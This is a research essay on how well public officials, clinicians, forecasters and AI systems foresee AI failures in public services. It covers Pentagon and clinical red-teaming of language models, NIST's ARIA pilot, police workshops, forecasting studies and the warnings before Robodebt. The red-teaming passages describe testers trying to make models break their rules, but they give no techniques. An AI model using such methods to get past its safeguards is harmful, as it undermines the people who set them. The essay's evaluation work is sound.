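### The Pentagon's 800 findings

The largest exercise of this kind with public service staff took place in American military medicine in autumn 2024. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine*, more than 200 clinicians and health care analysts tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The testers produced more than 800 findings of "potential biases and vulnerabilities".

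The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) led the exercise with Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that also worked on UNESCO's playbook. The participants were volunteers who worked with fictional patients. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* reports that the organisers masked the names of the models. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but would not give much more detail.

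The Pentagon does not appear to have published a full report. Its announcements don't define a finding or include the number of distinct findings, serious findings, or cases the participants tried. Participants averaged about four findings each. The total could be 800 different problems, or 20 problems that 40 people each reported. The Pentagon called the findings "potential", so it is also unclear whether anyone checked them.

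In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still described the study as unpublished. According to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, the Pentagon had said the exercise would lead to benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers. It had also said the exercise would lead to a playbook for other parts of the department. CDAO's *AI Assurance* page, where either might be expected to appear, has only the words "Coming Soon". Officials may well be using the results internally. There can be good reasons to keep some weaknesses private, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how often a fictional patient's allergy was omitted.

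The same health system has since adopted a related tool, so it could now check the 2024 findings against experience. Between 31 October and 11 December 2025, about 400 clinicians at four military hospitals and clinics tried software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The Defense Health Agency extended it to military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026. The agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) reports that clinicians spent much less time on notes and that patients liked the eye contact. It gives no error rates and does not mention the 2024 findings.

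The two uses differ a little, since the new software works from a conversation and the 2024 models summarised written notes, but both can leave out an allergy. If the agency keeps the recordings, clinicians could compare a few hundred drafts with them and count how many of the errors fall under headings from 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the Defense Department to test AI tools after it buys them as well as before, which would cover this comparison.

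### What clinicians found in two hours

Two smaller exercises in medicine published what the Pentagon did not. Most participants were not public officials, but the clinicians among them were in the same position as caseworkers because they knew the work but often not the technology.

Balazadeh and colleagues put 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, into 12 groups. Each group included at least one clinical expert and spent about two hours with four language models. The groups reported 32 prompts that produced a potentially harmful answer, which the organisers sorted into ten categories.

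Some of the failures would have been hard to spot without training. When one participant asked about surgery for a 79-year-old with knee pain, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement. The patient also had pain shooting down the back of her leg, which suggested sciatica, and a new knee would not have helped. Another participant gave the model the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after an operation, and it described a significant improvement.

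One failure resembles the benefits office's trouble with poor spelling. Someone asked a Llama model about "metamorphosia", meaning metamorphopsia, a condition that distorts vision. The model explained how caterpillars turn into butterflies.

Two to four months later the organisers tried the prompts again. On the model where participants had first seen the failure, 27 of 37 attempts failed again (some prompts had failed on more than one model). The original model did not repeat the caterpillar answer, but a smaller Llama model gave it. On other models, 62 of 103 attempts showed the same failure. This suggests that most failures found in a workshop will still be there when the tool goes live, provided the supplier doesn't change the model much. The retests did not measure how often real users would write such prompts.

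Chang and colleagues also recorded the successes. Their 80 participants, a mix of clinicians, medical and engineering students and technical staff, wrote prompts based on realistic clinical cases, and six medically trained reviewers rechecked the answers for problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. The researchers put the final set of 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT, and 303 of the 1,504 answers (20%) were inappropriate. Among summaries, 39 of 172 (23%) were inappropriate, and two thirds of those contained factual errors.

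An update can also make a model fail on prompts it used to answer properly. GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the prompts properly, but 81 of these (29%) failed on at least one of three newer versions. The newer versions were better overall, and each prompt had three chances to fail. Still, an office that tested its tool in the spring could find in the autumn that the tool now mishandles some letters it used to handle well. The office can check for this with little effort by keeping its 60 letters and rerunning them after every update, as Chang and colleagues did with their prompts when GPT-4o came out after their event.

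All these models are now several generations old, so the 20% is not a reliable estimate for a current product. Balazadeh and colleagues expect their categories of failure to last longer than any particular prompt.

The workshop's choice of prompts may be its more lasting lesson. Of the 32 prompts, 15 asked about treatment, seven about diagnosis and only two about documentation, the job the military health system later gave to AI across its hospitals. Only three of the failures were omissions, which hazard-analysis teams also tended to overlook. A person reading a fluent answer notices errors more easily than omissions. The caseworkers have an advantage in spotting omissions because they wrote the letters and know what the summary should contain.

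### Experts, ordinary users and scripts

Balazadeh and colleagues put technical people and clinicians in every group, so their results can't show who found what. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to a comparison in a pilot called ARIA. As Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a diet, and planning a trip. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, keeping a plot twist secret resembles protecting personal data.

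NIST tested the applications in three ways. An engineer ran a fixed script of prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and ordinary users tried to get the information they wanted. Experts then read the conversations and marked the problems, while the red teamers and users filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined these results into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and published three examples.

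| Application | Script | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Each row covers a different application with a different task, so NIST advises against comparing rows. Within each row, the methods gave different results. A buyer who relied on the script would have thought the travel planner nearly faultless and worried far more about the meal planner than its users did.

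Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, suggest several explanations for the meal planner results. Users may have missed problems that the experts saw, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble what people ask. Only 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary users completed questionnaires, so I would not put much weight on any single score.

The results for the television guide suggest more clearly that users miss things. The typical user strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers, but the experts who marked the users' conversations gave it 3.3 out of 10 for breaking its rules. The gap may partly exist because the experts also counted cases where the guide held back harmless information. In 111 of 964 decisions, experts could not tell whether an application had broken a rule.

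For the red-team part, Humane Intelligence opened enrolment to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people signed up. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exercises find harms that developers' own teams overlook, because the public brings a wider range of backgrounds. Its best example is probably a challenge that Singapore's government ran with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, covering nine countries and their languages. Testers looked for cultural bias, which an engineer who doesn't speak the language would struggle to judge. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which has an interest in the method, and the paper gives no count of harms that only the public found.

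The organisers also invited some of ARIA's 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference that October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the event uncovered 139 new ways to break the systems, but that the results were never published. Like the military findings, they can't help a department learn what such testers are good at.

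Automated testing can cover the most cases. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built software agents that vary medical prompts and check the answers for problems with robustness, privacy, bias and made-up content. Physicians then reviewed medically relevant failures. A benefits office could divide the work in the same way. Software could turn the caseworkers' 60 letters into thousands of variants, with different spellings or with the illness mentioned in a different paragraph, and the caseworkers would decide which of the resulting errors could cause somebody to lose her payments.

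Nobody seems to have had a public service's own staff, members of the public and an automated tester all test the same tool, and then compared the problems each found. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and the supplier's engineers could be a fourth group.

### How far a failed test predicts a failure in service

One argument for red-teaming is that it needs no forecasting skill. Once testers have seen a summary leave out a patient's dialysis, they don't have to estimate whether that could happen. This is an advantage over every method that relies on imagining failures, particularly as officials tend to be overconfident. NIST official Przybocki says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can also reveal effects "not known ahead of time".

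But somebody still has to choose what to test, and that takes foresight, as the shortage of documentation prompts in the clinicians' workshop suggests. The list should have few false alarms (high precision), but its recall depends on which letters the caseworkers thought to write.

The failure rate in a workshop is also a poor guide to the rate in service. In the invented exercise, 21 of 60 letters failed, or 35%. Suppose letters that awkward make up 2% of the office's post, and the tool gets 0.5% of the other letters wrong. The overall failure rate is then:

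0.02 × 35% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 1.2%

That is about a thirtieth of the workshop rate. If awkward letters made up 20% of the post, the rate would be 7.4%. The workshop results don't show which figure is closer to the real rate, so staff have to check a random sample of real letters. But a random sample can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 letter in 200, a sample of 60 has a 74% chance of missing it, so the office also needs to test awkward letters to find faults.

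Many exercises don't even record how often the system failed during the workshop. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected failures and not adequate answers, so they can't say how common the failures were. NIST's questionnaire asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, which is quick to answer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no agreement on the scope, structure or assessment of these exercises, and warned that using them to quiet every safety concern "verges on security theater".

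Staff who test a safe copy of the system will also miss some failures. The copy has no live files, so they won't discover, for example, that the post room's scans sometimes end up in the wrong claimant's record.

The most serious gap in these exercises is that they don't show how carefully caseworkers will check summaries in their daily work. During the exercise, everyone compares each summary with the letter because that is the task. Six months later, they have forty cases waiting and may check less carefully. The military's note-writing software has the same problem. Its main safeguard is that clinicians must review and approve every draft, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care*, but a test of the model can't establish whether they will still read the drafts closely after a thousand good ones.

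*Reality Check* (2025) recommends field testing alongside red-teaming. Field testing comes closer to showing whether people stop checking a tool's output, because evaluators watch how they use it in a realistic setting. NIST tested ordinary users this way, but a habit of not checking takes months to form, so a field test would have to last that long.

The benefits office could test for the habit. Three months after launch, a manager could slip ten fictional letters into the normal queue, each with a summary that omits something important, and count how many the caseworkers catch. She would need to warn staff beforehand that a test will happen at some point, and remove the fictional cases before anyone acts on them. If the caseworkers catch nine in the third month but only four when she repeats the test in the ninth, the office will know that its main safeguard is failing, perhaps before a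 real claimant loses any money.

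## Are officials good judges of AI risk compared with specialists and forecasters?

Identifying how an AI tool could fail and estimating how often it will fail are different skills. A caseworker who can write a letter that makes an AI summary tool fail may have no idea how often the tool will fail next year. Researchers have mostly studied the two skills in different people. Police officers, social workers and state officials have told them what could go wrong with AI, but hardly anyone has checked the answers against later events. The evidence on how well people estimate probabilities is better, because forecasts are easy to score, but most of it comes from intelligence analysts and from people who forecast as a hobby or a job.

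### Thirty people and thirteen police tools

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop on racial bias and AI in British policing. Of the 30 participants, 15 came from the police, 11 were community representatives and 4 were academics. They worked in six mixed groups in the morning and six new ones in the afternoon. Groups could rate each use of AI green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in a specific context, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and wrote down their reasons. Some groups ran out of time or left the rating blank, so no use has more than five ratings.

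| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's risk of reoffending | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Recruiting officers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reviewing body-worn video for misconduct | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
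| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dashboards that check for bias | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chatbot for the public | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Summarising community feedback | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gauging opinion from public data | 4 | 1 | 0 |

(A fifth group put the review of body-worn video between green and amber.)

Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright, but they count as rejected any use whose average rating was worse than amber. Only the reoffending scores got red from every group that rated them. More groups chose amber than red for predicting who will become a victim.

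The groups objected to the whole idea of reoffending scores. These tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, so if the police are more likely to arrest Black people, the scores will reflect that. Participants also asked whether a score would prevent any reoffending, and suggested asking instead what would help a person stop, such as housing or a job. They did not object to hotspot maps in the same way, although researchers have criticised the maps for similar reasons. They thought planning where to send officers was a reasonable aim, but wanted better data and a goal other than more arrests.

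The ratings for transcription ranged from green to red. The group that chose green considered whether the police would follow the rules on evidence, keep the data secure and train officers. The group that chose red considered victims and witnesses whom the software misunderstands, and expected this to harm Black people most. A force that consulted only the first group would have heard little about the people in the recordings. The benefits office could make the same mistake by asking only its data protection officer about the summary tool. Because the police and the community representatives sat at the same tables, the ratings can't show which of them were more cautious.

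Participants did recognise that staff might stop checking the AI's work, which is the hardest failure to foresee in the benefits office. They pointed out that officers might never verify an AI summary of an incident report, and that supervisors might lack the time to watch body-worn footage and rely on the AI instead. One group wrote of transcripts, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" But no group mentioned that a police force could use a bias dashboard to look fair without changing anything, a risk the researchers noticed afterwards.

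The organisers gave everyone an information sheet on each use of AI that included its known risks, so nobody can tell which failures the participants would have thought of without it.

A later event provides a small test of the participants' foresight. The groups that accepted live facial recognition wanted checks for racial bias, including bias in who is on the watchlist. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a study it had commissioned found significantly different performance for Black people. The usual concern is that the software mistakes innocent Black people for suspects. At the setting that prevented this, the system was more likely to spot wanted people who were Black than wanted people who were not. The participants foresaw the problem if naming "racial bias" is enough, but a stricter standard would require them to have described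 how the bias would arise.

Most participants came through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities. The police among them worked on those disparities or on new technology, so an ordinary custody sergeant might have given different answers. No one who refuses to work with the police took part. Every group went through the uses in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier argument may have affected the later ratings.

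The community representatives needed some encouragement to speak at first because they felt they knew too little about AI. Many of the police knew no more but spoke readily. An organiser who mistakes confidence for knowledge will therefore give officials' views too much weight.

### What front-line staff notice

Front-line staff have the advantage of seeing the cases. Since 2016, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a computer-generated risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's hotline workers for a study published in 2022. The workers knew things about families that the score did not take into account. They also found a flaw in its design by comparing it with their own job. The score predicted long-term outcomes, while they had to judge whether a child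 was safe now.

A technical fault that made the tool display some wrong scores for a time provided a better test of what the staff could notice. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These workers could see the details of each call, whereas a caseworker who no longer opens the original letters has nothing to check a summary against.

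People without technical knowledge can also criticise a system's design if someone explains the stages to them. In a 2023 study, Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to discuss an AI system's design with county workers, housing providers and homeless people. The system helps decide who gets scarce housing. Participants gave specific criticisms of its goal, its data and the way staff used it. The system was already in use, so criticising it was easier than foreseeing the faults of a new one.

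Officials don't always favour the tools their employers want. Jorgensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study that interviewed 40 people in Police Scotland and found them averse to risk prediction and facial recognition. Participants in the mixed workshop were more accepting than these interviewees. Another 2024 study, about a crime-mapping application, found that community members were more likely than police and technical experts to question why anyone wanted the tool. A department that invites only its own staff may get good criticism of how a tool works but little about whether to have it.

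What people are asked matters as much as who is asked. *AI Summit Roundtable Workshop*, from Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, summarises 2024 discussions on subjects from law enforcement to benefits. The organisers asked how AI could improve services, what "responsible AI" meant, how sectors could work together and how to ensure fair outcomes, but they did not ask what would go wrong.

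Most of the recorded answers are about as vague as the questions. They recommend ethical use, privacy and collaboration, advice too general to teach a manager anything. The group discussing risk talked about hackers, deepfakes and overpricing. A few answers described concrete failures. Staff at one agency spent a lot of time fact-checking a chatbot that drew only on the agency's own data, and the healthcare group warned of false alarms from systems that detect illness early. Each discussion lasted only half an hour, and the organisers had notes for only 12 of the 30 planned topics, so other concrete examples may have gone unrecorded. The chatbot example is the most useful one in the summary, and it came from someone whose colleagues were already using the tool.

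### Canadian analysts with a good record

Some officials are very good at estimating probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as 1 in 10 that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division worked out what had happened.

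The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the events' overall frequency as the probability. It depends on the events, so a forecaster can't change it. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that didn't. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events given those probabilities happened.

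Miscalibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. The analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each probability one step towards certainty, for example from 75% to 90%, cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to under 5. A manager can make this kind of correction once she has a record of past forecasts. But no adjustment will help a team that gives the same 30% probability to failures that happen and failures that don't.

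These results look very different from those of the officials in the NATO survey, who averaged 0.280 and were overconfident. The Canadian analysts worked on regions they knew well, usually had postgraduate degrees, and had time to think. Their managers reviewed the forecasts, other experts often commented, and the analysts had to defend what they wrote. The survey participants answered quick questions alone.

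The analysts also chose what to forecast, which might have made their task easier, but they did well on the harder questions too. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true, and the main score leaves these out. Counting them as half right or partly right raises it only to 0.090. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 more forecasts from intelligence reports and scored the 2,013 it could code. These forecasts were also well calibrated and underconfident, and the study found no sign that easy topics explained the result.

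Intelligence analysts don't run the services or countries they write about, so their warnings seldom prevent the events they forecast. They also regularly learn the answers to similar questions. Mandel and Barnes name weather forecasters and bridge players as other well-calibrated experts, and mention that doctors may be overconfident. A benefits manager forecasting next month's backlog is probably in a similar position, because she has watched backlogs for years, but she has no such record for a new AI tool.

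### Turning a register entry into a question

Officials who make forecasts in words can't find out how accurate they are until someone turns those forecasts into questions with checkable answers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, did this with 99 statements from 41 American intelligence reports. In their made-up example of a typical statement, a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence. They turned this into the question of whether two named groups would clash before 1 January 2014, with at least 100 deaths in a week and at least 10 on each side. They also defined who belonged to each group and which news reports would settle the question.

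The same steps work on a line from the benefits office's register, such as "Staff may rely too heavily on AI summaries".

| Part of the question | The office's version |
|---|---|
| Event | Caseworkers miss a serious omission in a fictional letter |
| Threshold | They miss it in more than 3 of 10 letters |
| Date | The test in the second week of March 2027 |
| Evidence | The manager's record, which another office checks |
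| Cancelled if | The office withdraws the tool or holds no test by 31 March |

The staff can now give a percentage, and in March the manager can score it. The narrower question doesn't cover everything the original entry did, because caseworkers who know a test is coming might catch all ten omissions and then go back to skimming. If the system logs whether staff open the scanned letter, the office could add another question, such as whether they will open it in fewer than half of cases in February.

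Stastny and Lehner also had experienced analysts read the reports and say what probability the text implied. If the readers' estimates differed widely, that would suggest the report had not made a meaningful forecast. The office can test entries in its register the same way in a few minutes. If five colleagues read "possible" as anything from 5% to 60%, the entry needs rewriting.

The researchers put the same 99 questions to a prediction market for American intelligence staff. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth than those the readers had drawn from the reports, by 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may overstate the market's advantage, because its traders could use news that came out after a report, and because the readers who estimated the reports' probabilities knew less about the subject than the writers did. Mandel argued in a 2019 commentary that it was too soon to say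 the market was more accurate.

The popular claim that talented amateurs beat professional analysts by about 30% calls for similar caution. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a version in which Philip Tetlock's forecasting team outperformed an intelligence-community market by 25% or 30%. Muehlhauser, a writer on forecasting, removed the claim from an essay in 2022 because the issue was complicated.

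### Officials who forecast for a score

The British government has run its own forecasting contest, Cosmic Bazaar, since April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and others made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. They came from 41 departments and several allied countries, but only about 200 people forecast regularly each month. Participants use only public information to answer questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date, and the site ranks them by accuracy.

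Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting platform, had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to the American forecasting platform INFER (2023). INFER announced that the two platforms would ask the same questions on science and technology, including AI. This could have allowed a comparison of officials with outsiders, but Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* says that the British results are not public. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice seeking a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. The notice doesn't mention Cosmic Bazaar, so it may concern a replacement or a separate project.

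Scoring forecasts can be awkward for senior people. Arc Digital reports that Tetlock suggested American intelligence agencies had stopped running such tournaments because they showed how inaccurate experienced staff were. Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters are anonymous, which presumably helps. A benefits office could also keep its forecasters anonymous by giving each person a number and publishing only the group's score.

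In the Czech FORPOL project, outsiders answered forecasting questions that officials set. Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank, ran it with the forecasting website Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. Sixteen institutions helped to write most of the 54 questions, which covered subjects much closer to public services than wars and elections, including the demand for teachers, debt relief and housing for Ukrainian refugees. An average of 72 people forecast on each question, and each institution got a written report.

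Only about a quarter of the project's promising contacts with officials lasted to the end. Officials wanted long-range forecasts, which nobody could score during the tournament, and fewer policy questions were suitable than the organisers had expected. The most useful questions were often about such specific indicators that forecasters lost interest, and the number taking part each week fell from about 160 to 40. Some subject experts refused to give probabilities at all. A few institutions acted on the results. Others said they had used them, but the organisers saw no evidence of it.

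The organisers' published accounts of FORPOL give no accuracy scores, but they describe an earlier success. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their forecasters' estimates led to scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees arriving in the Czech Republic, when widely quoted estimates for the end of the year were in the tens of thousands. More than 430,000 came. Organisers naturally pick their best example, but these scenarios affected planning for housing, schools and jobs.

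FORPOL's division of work between officials and forecasters would suit AI risks, because officials know which failures would matter and practised forecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. For a summary tool, though, the forecasters would need data on the tool's errors, which outsiders can't look up.

### Who was right about AI?

People who forecast well on other subjects have recently been poor at forecasting AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including specialists in those threats and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

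| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The specialists did better, but they too gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. So the specialists' advantage on AI probably came from knowing the field rather than from being better forecasters in general.

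Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts of AI progress for the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed it by July. Todd was more optimistic than most but still too cautious. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

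These forecasts are about what AI can do, and a department mostly needs to know how it will fail, but a wrong view of AI progress can still distort its risk register. An official who expects AI to stay clumsy will list plenty of errors like invented dates, but may not ask what happens when summaries are so good that nobody checks them, or when claimants use AI to write twenty-page letters. Specialists are better judges of AI progress, though even their recent estimates of what AI would soon be able to do have been too low.

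In the institute's results, individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. A group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. It may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not outperform the trend rule. The benefits office should therefore start with last month's error rate, if it has one, and ask staff for reasons to expect a different rate.

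The institute also couldn't use accuracy on the short-term questions to judge who was right about long-term danger, because good and bad forecasters gave similar estimates of the risk of human extinction. Choosing advisers by their forecasting record makes sense for next year's problems, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with problems in 2100.

### AI systems as forecasters

Departments can now ask AI systems for forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction sites, many of which are about one-off events. The comparison was not quite direct, because the institute had last collected the superforecasters'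 predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

Contests between people and AI on the same questions have given similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points.

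AI forecasting systems would save a department money. Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He adds that general models such as ChatGPT are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. An office that doubts its own estimate of how often a summary tool will invent dates could ask an AI system for an estimate based on published tests of similar tools.

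The forecasting contests are mostly about public events, which are widely written about. An AI system can't work out how many claimants mention an illness on the last page of a letter unless the office gives it some letters. Offices also often need conditional forecasts, such as how far the error rate would fall if a second person checked the summaries. Alexander lists these among the things AI forecasters haven't yet proved they can do. A department could test this by asking for forecasts of the error rate with and without the check, then using the check in half of its teams and comparing the results with the forecasts.

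### When AI drafts the list of harms

Many offices will be tempted to have a language model draft the register and then ask staff to correct it. There is some evidence that this could help staff notice more failures, and some that it could stop them thinking.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked online workers and a language model to list the harms that five uses of AI could cause, with prompts about who could be affected and what the AI might get wrong. Together they listed 4,113 harms, a more varied set than either the workers or the model produced alone. In a 2024 study by Zijie Wang and colleagues, 42 people designing AI applications used a tool that showed them news of past incidents and let them edit AI-written lists of harms. Afterwards, they were better at thinking of harms on their own.

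Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in a design task. Among 60 people asked to sketch ideas for a chatbot's appearance, those who used an AI image generator produced fewer and less varied ideas and stayed closer to an example they had seen. Sketching a chatbot is very different from listing how a benefits office could fail, but people who start from a finished list could also think of fewer and less varied failures and stay close to those on the list.

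None of these studies used officials as participants or checked the ideas against failures that later happened. The lung radiotherapy analysis, which started from one physicist's draft, comes a little closer because its list was compared with incident reports. The list did about as well as those in the other two hospital comparisons, so starting from a draft doesn't necessarily make the result worse, at least when the draft's author knows the department. But the team didn't add the delays and forgotten scans missing from the draft.

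Staff should write their own lists of possible harms before they see the model's, because it is hard to notice what a drafted list leaves out. The organiser can then combine the lists and note where each entry came from. A year later, the office can count how many of the actual failures were on each list.

Two offices that ask the same model to list failures will get similar lists, so the overlap between the lists can't show how many failures both missed. Comparing the staff's own list with the model's works better, although both will probably miss failures that are peculiar to the office and have never come up before.

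## Were there warnings before public-service algorithms failed?

Researchers can also test foresight by starting from systems that failed and looking for people who had predicted the failure. Inquiries have already done most of this work for Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and England's 2020 exam grades. In all three, someone had described the problem in writing while there was still time to prevent much of the harm. The evidence is more mixed for Amsterdam's trial of a welfare algorithm and for two recent failures of generative AI in Britain.

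### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was not AI in the modern sense. The software took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income that person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. It is relevant here because software took over a check that staff used to make and repeated one mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases, as a language model could. Its failure was easier to foresee than most AI failures because the calculation was simple enough for anyone to understand.

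Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual pay was $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If she couldn't prove otherwise, the government would demand money back.

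In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a new Robodebt settlement with A$475 million in compensation. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The government had expected to save A$4.8 billion. It saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

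The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. This table draws on the same summary and on Macdonald (2023), *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | A Social Services policy official called averaging "flawed" in an email, and the department's lawyers doubted that it was lawful | Human Services carried on |
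| 2014 | Human Services found that over 95% of averaged debts differed from those its staff worked out by hand | Human Services carried on |
| January 2015 | A Social Services manager strongly advised against the scheme by email | Human Services removed the references to averaging from its proposal |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and a help desk, then went to her directors | The scheme grew, and in January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns |
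| March 2017 | An appeals tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful | Human Services did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| Mid-2017 | PwC, a consultancy, had almost finished a critical report | The head of the department decided not to take delivery of it |
| July 2017 | The tax office told Human Services to explain how it was using tax data or stop | The scheme ran for two more years |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt | Averaging ended in November |

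The first three warnings came before launch. They identified the fault and explained why it would happen, and one included a measurement of how often. A hazard-analysis workshop could hardly have done better. Taylor, who objected later, had seen in individual cases the same problem the lawyers had found in the statute. She told her managers that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded.

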